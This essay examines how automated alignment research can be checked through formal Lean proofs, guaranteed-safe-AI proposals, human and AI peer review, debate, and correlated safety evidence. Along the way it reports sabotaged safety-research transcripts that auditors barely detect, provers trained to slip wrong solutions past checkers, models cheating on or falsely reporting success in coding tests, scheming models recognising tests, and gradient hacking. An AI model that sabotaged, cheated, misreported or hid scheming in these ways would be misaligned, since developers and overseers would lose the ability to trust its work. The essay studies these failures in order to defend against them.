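Sometimes the formal proof covers less than the paper. Buzzard reports that for about 38 (13%) of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the Lean code proves a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that it did.

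The same gap appears in OpenAI's December papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must also have its smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the formal proof establishes one counterexample. That is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the papers also claim that infinitely many counterexamples exist, which the formal proof doesn't cover.

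Formal statements can also be unfaithful even when people write them. The benchmark miniF2F contains 488 competition-style problems, each in English and in formal language. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh found discrepancies between the two versions for more than half the problems. Their count includes simplifications, such as a formal version that supplies the answer a contestant would have to find. *ReForm* (2025), a study of automatic translation into Lean, reports that human experts made errors of meaning in up to 38.5% of the formal statements it examined.

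These rates come from fairly short textbook and competition problems, and they include errors that make a problem harder or impossible to prove, so they don't show how often an accepted proof establishes the wrong thing. A Google DeepMind study comes closer to measuring this, although its proofs were in ordinary language. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran an AI agent on 700 questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Experts were able to grade 200 of the answers that the agent's own checker had accepted.

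| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but not for the intended question | 50 |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 |

So about four in five of the 63 technically correct answers didn't address the problem Erdős meant. He often stated problems loosely, and a literal reading might have a trivial answer that he obviously didn't want. Requiring a formal proof would have exposed many of the 137 wrong answers. But if someone had formalised the questions literally, Lean would have accepted the 50 answers to unintended readings as readily as the 13 that addressed the intended problem. A developer who rewarded agents for accepted proofs would therefore partly reward them for finding the easy reading.

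Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) prove in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. They also argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not follow the written proof published with it. Their general result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't predict how often a translation of an ordinary paper will go wrong.

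A mismatch between the Lean proof and the written proof matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. They just need the formal statement to be right and the kernel to accept some proof of it. But people also read proofs to learn why a result holds, and in alignment research they may want to reuse the argument for the next model. If the Lean proof uses a different argument, it doesn't show that the written one is sound.

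One defence against misreadings is to have two agents formalise the same English claim separately, then ask for a formal proof that the two versions are equivalent. This would expose a mistake that only one agent made. Two agents running on the same model could still share a misreading, just as they could repeat the same bug in a replication.

### Which alignment claims can be stated formally

A useful formal statement needs an exact definition for every term. The invented paper's main claim, that a training method halves deception, doesn't meet this requirement. Formal definitions of deception exist. In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), for example, Ward, Toni and colleagues define it roughly as intentionally causing someone to believe something false that the deceiver doesn't believe. But proving that a particular language model never deceives in this sense would require defining its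 beliefs and intentions in terms of its billions of numerical weights, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

The theorem in the invented paper would probably concern an idealised version of the method, perhaps with unlimited data and training that always finds the best solution. Lean could confirm the theorem, and it might be a good reason to try the method, but it would provide little evidence about a model that trained for two days on eight GPUs.

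Theorems about debate, a method in which two AI systems argue before a judge, have a similar form. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that an honest debater can win without doing vastly more work than the original computation needed, even against a dishonest opponent with far more computing power. The judge must consult a person only a limited number of times, however long the computation is. Irving has since written a Lean proof of one of the main versions of the result.

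That theorem is useful because it settles a question about the rules of debate, and a flaw in those rules would make experiments with debate pointless. It assumes that the person answers small questions correctly. That assumption may fail on fuzzy, hard-to-supervise tasks, where human judgement is systematically flawed, and only experiments with people can test whether it holds.

Researchers have also proved facts about trained networks. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained tiny networks similar to language models to pick the largest of several numbers, then proved lower bounds on their accuracy. With four numbers, each from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, so a computer can give a complete but long proof by trying them all.

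Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs by working out how the networks did the task. If a network mostly attends to the largest number, a proof can bound the effect of everything else without running the network on every input. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, but a better understanding of the network strengthened them. The main obstacle was small unexplained errors, because a proof has to assume that they all add up in the worst way.

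A language model has too many possible inputs to try them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens. A proof would need a compact explanation of the whole model, and many more unexplained errors could accumulate than in a small network. Compact proofs are currently more useful for testing whether researchers understand a small network than for certifying a large one.

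Ordinary software is much easier to verify. In 2009 a team led by Gerwin Klein completed a formal proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof took about 200,000 lines to cover about 8,700 lines of C code. AI should make such proofs far less work, and automated research depends on plenty of software worth verifying this way. For example, a developer could prove that agents can't alter the experiment log, or that the evaluator never reveals a test question.

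If the specification for the invented paper's scoring script requires that a blank answer never counts as truthful, a proof would rule out the bug described earlier. But whoever writes the specification has to think of blank answers, and a person who had thought of them would probably have written the script correctly too.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes using three components to get formal guarantees about what an AI system does in the world. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, for example that an AI running a chemical plant has less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing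 a toxic leak.

Such a proof is attractive because it would hold even if the AI were trying to cause harm. A scheming model can recognise a test and behave well until it is over, but a proof covers its behaviour in every situation that the world model includes. Untrusted agents could also do the hard work of finding the proof, and people would need to examine only the world model and the specification.

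Critics object that claims about the physical world and human harm are hard to prove formally. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, so a proof about the physical world is only as good as the model that connects the symbols to the world. Nobody has a model of the human body detailed enough to prove that a new molecule is harmless, let alone a model of society detailed enough to prove the same of an essay. Harm is also hard to specify because people disagree about it. For example, a message that persuades a patient to stop taking a drug could be good advice or could do serious harm.

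In Dalrymple and colleagues' approach, the world model can allow for a wide range of possibilities rather than predict what will happen, and the guarantee holds as long as reality stays within that range. The specification for a chemical plant can limit temperatures and pressures without defining what is good for people. If the sensors detect something the world model had ruled out, the system can hand control to a simple backup that shuts the plant down.

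These replies are convincing for a chemical plant but much less convincing for a general assistant. A world model loose enough to include everything a person might do after reading a message would include terrible outcomes for almost any message, so the verifier could approve very little. A backup controller also helps only if someone can detect the trouble in time to act, and bad advice may do its damage months later.

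Experience with verified software supports a middle position. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues found 16 bugs, some of them serious, in three systems that each came with a formal proof. None was in the core protocols that the proofs covered. The bugs arose where the verified parts relied on false assumptions, for instance about the operating system or the network. Verification seems to work very well for the parts it covers and to leave faults mainly where those parts meet the rest of the world, which is where most of the problem lies for an AI that talks to people.

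An AI developer could still use machine-checked proofs for the systems around its research agents, such as the sandbox and the controls on who can copy a model's weights, because these are engineered systems with clear rules. But nobody has written an adequate specification for the question that alignment research is mainly meant to answer, which is whether the next model has aims of its own.

### What it costs to check a proof and a statement

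A computer checks the proof, but a person still has to check what the statement means. The table compares the size of the two jobs, using Buzzard's counts for the statements. The last column excludes lines already in Mathlib, because human experts have checked them.

| Theorem | Lean code for the proof | New lines needed to understand the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13.4 million lines | A few |
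| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million lines | About 5,600 |
| Hodge conjecture | No proof yet | Over 10,000 |

Checking a long proof can take a lot of computing power. The Fermat code is about five times as long as Mathlib but took nearly 20 times as long to compile, on a machine with 96 processor cores, and Buzzard's own computer had run out of memory. But checking needs almost no human attention, and a developer can buy more computing power when its agents write more proofs. For smaller projects, *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model can use to verify their own papers.

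Reading the statements takes far less time than reading the proofs. The ten OpenAI results from August fill 249 pages, but noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader who trusts the kernel has only twelve formal statements to examine. Readers save less time when a statement depends on many new definitions, because they have to check those too. In November Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked Axiom's definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional entries in the classification.

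He thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom proved it. If the agents had defined one of those groups wrongly, the list would probably have been incomplete, the theorem would have been false, and no proof would have existed. Proving a theorem about safety is no evidence that its definition of safety is sound, because a mistake like the one in `SafePolicy` makes the theorem easier to prove.

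The human work therefore grows with the number of new definitions, however long the proofs are. Suppose a careful reader checks 100 lines an hour, and agents produce 10,000 theorems about AI safety. If each theorem comes with 50 lines of its own definitions, the checking takes 5,000 hours, or nearly three years for one person. If all the theorems share a library of 5,600 lines and each adds only a five-line statement, the checking takes about 556 hours.

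Alignment research has no library of agreed definitions on the scale of Mathlib, which more than 700 people have helped build. Until it has one, each agent will tend to supply its own definition of "safe", "monitored" or "honest" along with its proof. A developer can at least have people settle the definitions before any agent starts proving things, and use comparator to reject any proof that changes them.

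## Review by people and by other AI models

Suppose the study cited in the invented paper exists, the 15% is in the logs, rerunning the code gives 15% again, and a hidden test gives nearly the same figure. The agent got this result by training the model on 10,000 honest conversations, and it concludes that the honesty of those conversations made the model less deceptive. But it never trained a second copy on 10,000 ordinary conversations. The conclusion could therefore be wrong even if every number in the paper is right, because any extra training of that length might have cut the rate to 15%.

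The second copy is a control, and no log or rerun will show that it is missing. A reviewer, either a person or another AI model, has to read the paper and ask what experiment the agent should have run. The reviewer also has to check whether the design can answer the question and whether the data support the conclusion.

### How many errors human reviewers find

Medical journals have measured how well reviewers catch errors by planting some in papers. Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that a journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers (*Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers*). Those who replied noticed two on average. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports significantly changed that number.

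In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues randomly assigned 607 *BMJ* reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught course or no training. The reviewers received three papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, they found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 major errors per paper, about a third at best. They most often caught a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, but fewer than 40% of the reviewers who didn't recommend rejection mentioned it.

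Training reviewers helped a little, but not for long. Soon after training, the trained groups found about three major errors, compared with about two for the untrained group. Six months later, the benefit was no longer apparent, according to ASAPbio's summary of the trial. A Cochrane review of ten studies concludes only that training may slightly improve error detection.

These reviewers were mostly busy volunteers who saw only a manuscript. An AI developer could pay specialists to spend days on one project and give them the whole research record. That ought to help, but it may not be enough. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a November 2026 audit of safety-research records by Redwood Research. Human auditors separated sabotaged from honest projects little better than chance (an AUROC of 0.59,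 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), and the best models scored somewhat higher.

### Relying on a model's advice

Giving human reviewers an AI assistant may not solve the problem, because people tend to trust automated advice too much. In the reproduction trial described earlier, teams that could use ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the ratings were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the AI rating was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly, so experience protected them only partly.

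The evidence from peer review is less direct. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an analysis of ICLR reviews in which AI-assisted reviews scored papers about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same papers. This suggests that AI help changes verdicts, but it isn't evidence that reviewers accepted bad advice.

A developer could have reviewers write down their own verdict before they see the model's. That way the reviewers would at least look for faults themselves, though they might still abandon a correct objection after seeing the model's verdict.

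### Whether AI reviewers find real errors

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a benchmark that tests whether models can find errors that a paper's authors have admitted. It contains 83 papers with 91 errors, each serious enough to need a correction or retraction. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them. Only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a listed one, so a person would have to check about 16 reports for each match. When the researchers ran a model eight times, it rarely found the same errors again.

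A year later, Google reported much better results on part of the same benchmark, the 29 errors in proofs and equations from mathematics and computer science papers (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*). Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%) in a single pass. Google's tool, which runs on the same model, found 26 (89.7%). The tool splits a paper into parts, spends more computing power on the harder ones, then combines the reports and checks them against web searches.

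The 21% and 90% results, a year apart, are not directly comparable. o3 was already strongest on proof errors, finding 62.6% of those in SPOT when it had four attempts. Google's grader was also more lenient than the original, accepting any logically equivalent description of an error. The corrections and retractions were public by 2026, so the newer model may have seen some of them in training. The gap between 55.2% and 89.7% is more reliable because both results used the same model and grader.

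Jayaram and colleagues don't report how many of the tool's flags were wrong, but they surveyed authors who had used an earlier version before submitting to two conferences. At one conference 56% said the feedback was mostly or entirely grounded in fact, and at the other 65% did, so many authors had to separate real problems from imaginary ones.

### Tests with planted errors

SPOT contains only two errors in experimental set-up, so it provides almost no evidence about design flaws. Several groups have instead planted errors in papers, as the medical journals did.

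Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers by altering or deleting text. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, covered eight fields and included flaws such as reversed cause and effect and misread results. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers. *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 papers, each with one error in a finding, result or conclusion.

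| Test | Best reviewer | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Litvak | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
| Nguyen, Hao and colleagues | OpenAIReview, running on GPT-5.5 | 71.6% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | Skepthical, which combines models from three developers | 70.6% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 81.1% |
| *ProReviewer* | ProReviewer, running on a small open model | 27% |

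The 27% is discouraging because reviewers are supposed to catch wrong conclusions. But the systems in that test ran on weaker models and wrote ordinary reviews, and an error counted as found only if the review listed it among the paper's weaknesses. OpenAIReview checks a paper passage by passage against a running summary, and it caught 83.3% of the false claims planted in its test and 85.2% of the experimental errors. Models released since these tests would probably do better.

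Instructions also greatly affect how many errors an AI reviewer finds. When Zubeldia and colleagues asked only for a referee report, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11% to 12% of the errors. With detailed instructions on what to check, it found 37% in astrophysics and 51% in machine learning.

Apart from ProReviewer, the best AI reviewers in these tests found two to three times the share of errors that the *BMJ*'s reviewers did. The comparison is loose because the papers and errors were different. Language models also planted many of the errors in the recent tests, and a model may tend to plant mistakes that other models can detect.

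### What AI reviewers overlook

Every system Litvak tested missed the same seven of the 100 errors, and all seven were omissions. In one paper, he had deleted the details of the preregistration and a statement that all measures had been reported. No system's output mentioned that there might be unreported measures. Deletions are harder to spot than altered text because a reviewer has to know what a complete paper would contain.

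The missing control in the invented paper is also an omission. Zubeldia and colleagues left missing controls out of their test because such faults are hard to score objectively. At the machine-learning conference, 31% of the authors surveyed said they had run new experiments after reading the Google tool's comments, which is some evidence that models can suggest missing experiments. But the survey doesn't show how often the tool overlooked an experiment that a paper needed.

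Flaws are easier to detect when they are visible in the paper's text. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) gave several models a published paper on gesture recognition in which the training and test data were not independent. Every model identified the problem from the text alone. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one paper, and the models could not have detected the flaw in a write-up by an agent that left out how the data were split.

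Models can also catch small faults more reliably than important ones. Among the general errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted, the capable reviewers caught 54% of typos in astrophysics papers and 71% in machine-learning papers. They caught only 41% and 45% of a more serious group, including results that didn't fit the methods and references to evidence that wasn't there.

Human and AI reviewers seem to concentrate on different things. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues compared AI comments with the official reviews of 70 conference papers. Human reviewers wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as whether the idea was new or the scope too narrow. AI reviewers wrote most of the comments on experiments, claims and mathematics. A developer that can use both should probably have people focus on whether the study answers the right question.

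### False alarms

In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and caught 71 errors. Many of the other comments may have been fair criticisms of the original papers, but someone would have to read them all to find out.

Estimates of precision differ widely because researchers count false alarms differently. SPOT treats every flag that isn't on its list of errors as false, which gave o3 a precision of 6.1%. Zubeldia and colleagues ran their reviewers on unaltered papers and counted a flag as a false alarm only if a panel of models or a program found it clearly false. By this measure, most of the capable reviewers were wrong less than 10% of the time. SPOT's method underestimates precision if the papers contain real errors missing from its list, while the panel's judgments lead to an overestimate if it makes the same mistakes as the reviewers.

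False alarms were also concentrated among the mathematical flags. The panel rejected 3% of flags about general problems, but the automated checks rejected 30% of the mathematical flags in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. A person could therefore take the general flags fairly seriously and check the mathematical ones with a program before relying on them.

Users were less satisfied than the panel. When Nguyen, Hao and colleagues put OpenAIReview online, users disliked 283 of the 690 comments they voted on, most often because the comment was wrong or trivial. They voted on only 2.5% of comments, so these votes may not be typical.

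Telling a model to be stricter can do more harm than good. *SoundnessBench* (2026) asked models to judge research proposals. The models were too lenient on subtle flaws under ordinary instructions, but under aggressive instructions they wrongly rejected about 64% of the sound proposals on average, and 61% of the sound proposals from papers that conferences had selected for talks or special attention.

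### When two reviewers miss the same faults

A second reviewer helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. If each misses 20% of faults and their misses are independent, 4% of faults (0.2 × 0.2) will get past both. If they always miss the same faults, 20% will get past both, the same as with one reviewer.

Most pairs fall somewhere in between. If m is the share that each reviewer misses and r is the correlation between their misses (0 if they are independent, 1 if they are identical), then:

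share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

With m at 0.2 and a correlation of 0.56, the chance that both reviewers miss an error is 0.04 + 0.56 × 0.16, or about 13%. The second reviewer therefore catches about a third of what the first one missed, instead of the four-fifths expected if their misses were independent.

The figure of 0.56 comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two chatbot answers. Each was right about 92% of the time, but two of them made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. The researchers convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

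n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

A majority vote of the three judges was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one of them alone. On a second dataset, the vote scored 68%, slightly below the judges' average of 71%.

Choosing models from different developers made little difference. On the first dataset, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same for older models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. After adjusting for the models' accuracy, sharing a developer added only about two percentage points. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so the problem may get worse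 as models improve.

A very different model may be more independent but less useful. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority vote improved only from 90.0% to 91.5%. A different kind of system is not necessarily independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built specially for grading.

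A second reviewer seems to help more when the task is to search a paper for faults. In a study by Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, the best single model found 71.6% of the errors, and six models pooled together found 83.3%. However, the models' misses were far from independent. Individually, the models missed between 28% and 67% of the errors. If those misses had been independent, all six models would have missed the same error in less than 1% of cases, but this happened in about 17%.

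Giving reviewers different jobs may help more than using models from different companies. Zubeldia and colleagues compared systems in astrophysics, and two of the strongest were Skepthical, which had to open the cited papers, and Claude Code, which wrote programs to check the numbers. The two systems' detections correlated at 0.27 overall and at about 0.04 for errors in citations and numbers. Claude Code's detections correlated at 0.48 with those of single models that had the same detailed instructions.

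### A preference for model-written papers

AI reviewers may also favor papers that read like their own writing. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), Li, Gu and colleagues had an AI agent write papers on the same topics as real conference submissions. An AI reviewer scored the agent's paper higher in 66% of the pairs and the human paper higher in 26%, a preference that human judges did not share.

To save time, the researchers had the agent write up predicted results instead of running experiments, so the AI reviewer was preferring papers with made-up data. This fits FabScore's finding that AI reviewers missed over 85% of the fabrications FabScore detected. Li and colleagues also found that the reviewer persistently gave low scores to human papers that discussed risks or fairness, which people considered valuable. That would be a serious bias in alignment research, where much of the work is finding risks.

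It is less clear whether models favour their own writing over that of other models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), all eight judges ranked their own medical answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. But of the 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight favoured their own output, nine marked it down, and three were close to neutral. The bias evidently depends on the model, the task and how researchers measure it.

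*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five older models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. The models showed no detectable extra preference for their own text, but all five preferred model-written text. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people. Using another developer's model as the reviewer can remove a model's preference for its own work, but not a preference that all the models share.

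### Debate

Debate between two models reduces the work for the judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, because the second model looks for the weak point in the first one's argument. In the invented case, the first model argues that honest conversations made the model less deceptive. Its opponent replies that the agent never tried ordinary conversations. The first model must now point to a control run in the logs or concede. The judge only has to check whether that run exists instead of reviewing the whole paper. If the dispute is more complicated, the debaters can keep narrowing it until they reach a point the judge can settle.

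Debate works well when the debaters can see something the judge can't. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges had not read. The debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed which quotations were real. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. For model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

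The benefit of debate is much less certain when the judge has the same information as the debaters but finds the problem hard. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks. On every task, debate worked better than having a single model argue for an answer. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped on questions about a text the judge couldn't see, but results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters could.

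Reviewers of research can go wrong because they lack information or because they judge it badly. Someone with only an afternoon can't read a million lines of logs, but a debater can point them to the relevant line. A judge may also have all the facts and still misjudge whether the results of a deception test on a small model apply to the next large one. Debate can't fix this if the judge's judgement is systematically flawed.

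Debate also relies on one debater knowing where the flaw is. In experiments with human debaters, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found that a dishonest debater could make an argument so long and tangled that the honest one knew it was wrong but couldn't say where. Both debaters can also share a mistake. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for software flaws in which more than 80 agents, including some assigned to attack the finding, unanimously agreed that a security flaw was real when it wasn't. A single practical test refuted it. If an experiment can settle a disputed point in a research paper, running the experiment is better than another round of argument.

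### Explanations that a weaker checker can follow

A developer can also train the generator to explain its work in a way that makes mistakes easier to see. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics problems for *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a large model, the prover, together with a much smaller one, the verifier, in repeated rounds:

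1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A "helpful" prover earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A "sneaky" prover earns rewards for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.
4. The verifier trains again on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones.

The sneaky prover's solutions train the verifier to look for real mistakes, so the helpful prover has to write solutions that pass this check. As training went on, people with little time to check the helpful prover's solutions judged them more accurately, although they had taken no part in the training. When the researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became harder for people to check.

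The helpful prover's explanations became clearer, but its accuracy rose only about half as much as that of a model trained purely to be correct. The sneaky prover's wrong solutions also became harder for people to detect, so the same training can teach a model to mislead.

The larger obstacle for alignment research is that this training requires a known answer to every problem, which the researchers used to reward the helpful prover and train the verifier. Nobody has a large set of research conclusions labelled right or wrong, least of all for the fuzzy questions where reviewers most need help. A developer could train on problems with clear answers and hope that the habit of clear explanation carries over to research, but an agent can clearly explain every step of the invented experiment without mentioning the control it never ran.

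## Combining checked results into a judgement of safety

Suppose the agent runs the missing control and finds that ordinary conversations have no effect. The invented paper now passes every check. So do several hundred others, and the developer has to decide whether its next model is safe to deploy.

To decide, it needs an overall safety assessment, which uses many pieces of research to estimate how likely the model is to be safe. The most formal kind is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. A risk report or one person's opinion can also serve. Bowkis and colleagues count a model as safe if it isn't scheming. They argue that such an assessment can be disastrously wrong even if no agent sabotaged anything and every paper is correct. People can misjudge what a correct result implies about the model, or combine correct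 results as though they were independent.

### Proxies for alignment

Nobody can safely test whether a powerful model would abuse real power, so researchers measure proxies, such as a model's answers on honesty tests, the behaviour of model organisms, or signals from probes that read a network's internal activity.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is to obtain. For example, testing a drug in a petri dish is safe but may not predict what the drug does to people. Giving it to patients is far more informative but may kill them. Researchers who want more productive models can use tests between these extremes, and a company can usually survive failing even the most direct test, which is whether the model makes money. Alignment may have very few tests that are both safe and reasonably direct.

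The invented paper found that a small model gave fewer deceptive answers on one test. To treat this as evidence that the next model is safe, the developer has to make three assumptions that rerunning the code does not test: that the test questions resemble real situations, that the large model responds to the training as the small one did, and that a model that lies less when questioned is also less likely to scheme.

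*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) replies directly to Bowkis and colleagues. Chen, Wen and Kirchner consider their kind of research comparatively safe to automate because they judge whether a fix works by an objective benchmark instead of relying on a fallible person. This is a good reply to the worry that a reviewer will approve a fix that does nothing. But people chose the benchmarks, and someone still has to decide how much a better score should reassure anyone about a different model. Anthropic concedes that evaluations like Petri are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that some failures may be too rare or too new for any benchmark to measure.

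### Ten studies that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues think that imperfect proxies will often fail for related reasons, so combining several may not produce strong evidence. The agents share weights, training data and the biases of whatever model graded them in training. Human reviewers also share biases, and whole research programmes rely on the same methods and concepts. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but all assume the persona selection model, a theory of why AI assistants might behave like humans. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong.

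Suppose each of ten studies reports "safe" with probability 0.9 if the model is safe and 0.3 if it isn't. One "safe" report multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 0.9 ÷ 0.3, or 3. If the studies are independent, ten such reports multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. A developer who began with even odds would then put the risk that the model is unsafe at about 1 in 59,000.

Now suppose all ten studies assume that the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test. There is a 20% chance that this is false, in which case an unsafe model passes each study as easily as a safe one, with probability 0.9. The multiplier for n passes is the chance that a safe model passes them all, divided by the chance that an unsafe one does:

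0.9ⁿ ÷ (0.8 × 0.3ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.9ⁿ)

A safe model passes all ten studies 34.9% of the time. An unsafe model almost never does if the assumption holds, but it passes as often as a safe one if the assumption fails. The assumption has a 20% chance of failing, so an unsafe model passes all ten about 7% of the time (0.2 × 34.9%). Passing all ten therefore multiplies the odds that the model is safe by about 5 (34.9 ÷ 7). If those odds were even beforehand, the risk that the model is unsafe falls to 1 in 6.

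| Studies that all report "safe" | Multiplier if independent | Multiplier with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.14 |
| 2 | 9 | 3.46 |
| 5 | 243 | 4.92 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 5.00 |
| 100 | about 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 5.00 |

After the fifth study, more studies of the same kind add almost nothing, because none of them tests the assumption, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from the chance that it is false. That chance is 20%, so the multiplier can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5. Research that cut the chance to 5% would raise the limit to 20.

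It also helps if the studies rely on different assumptions. If five of the studies relied on one assumption and five on another, each with its own independent 20% chance of failing, the ten together would multiply the odds that the model is safe by about 24. With five such assumptions, each behind two studies, the multiplier would be about 500. But the developer would have to be sure that the assumptions were separate. If there were even a 1% chance that some unnoticed assumption lay behind all ten studies and would let an unsafe model pass as easily as a safe one, the multiplier could not exceed 100.

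Dependence can also appear suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately influences its own training. Papers on many subjects may have reasonably ignored this possibility, and they would all become unreliable at once if the next model learned to do it.

### Whether errors in AI research are harder to spot

Human researchers also rely on proxies and share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why the resulting errors may be harder to spot when AI does the research, though the evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

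The best-supported reason is that AI research may be more correlated. In Anthropic's August study, 98% of the methods that agents proposed against sycophancy used the same published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In the April experiment, Wen and colleagues sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families and found that agents without assigned starting points soon crowded into a few of them. Different models also tend to make the same mistakes when they act as judges. This evidence is indirect, because agents can share a method without sharing an error, and human researchers follow fashions too. Assigning each agent a different direction prevented the crowding in the April experiment, and in the immigration study described earlier, Codex's runs varied about as much as the human teams did.

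Some evidence supports the claim that optimisation pressure leaves the errors people are worst at finding. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which tends to remove the mistakes that people notice and leave the rest. In OpenAI's prover-verifier experiment, a model deliberately trained to fool a checker wrote wrong solutions that people also found harder to detect. Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Those tests show that models produce false work, but not that the errors left after review are the hardest for people to find, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

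The volume of research is growing, and people who have to review a lot of it quickly will probably miss more. Bowkis and colleagues also expect a larger body of evidence to contain more complicated correlations that are harder to notice, which is plausible but untested.

The argument about alien mistakes, errors unlike those people make, relies on examples. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`, and the model under test could read the name and realise it was being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not look for it. Nobody has counted how often such mistakes occur or how often reviewers miss them.

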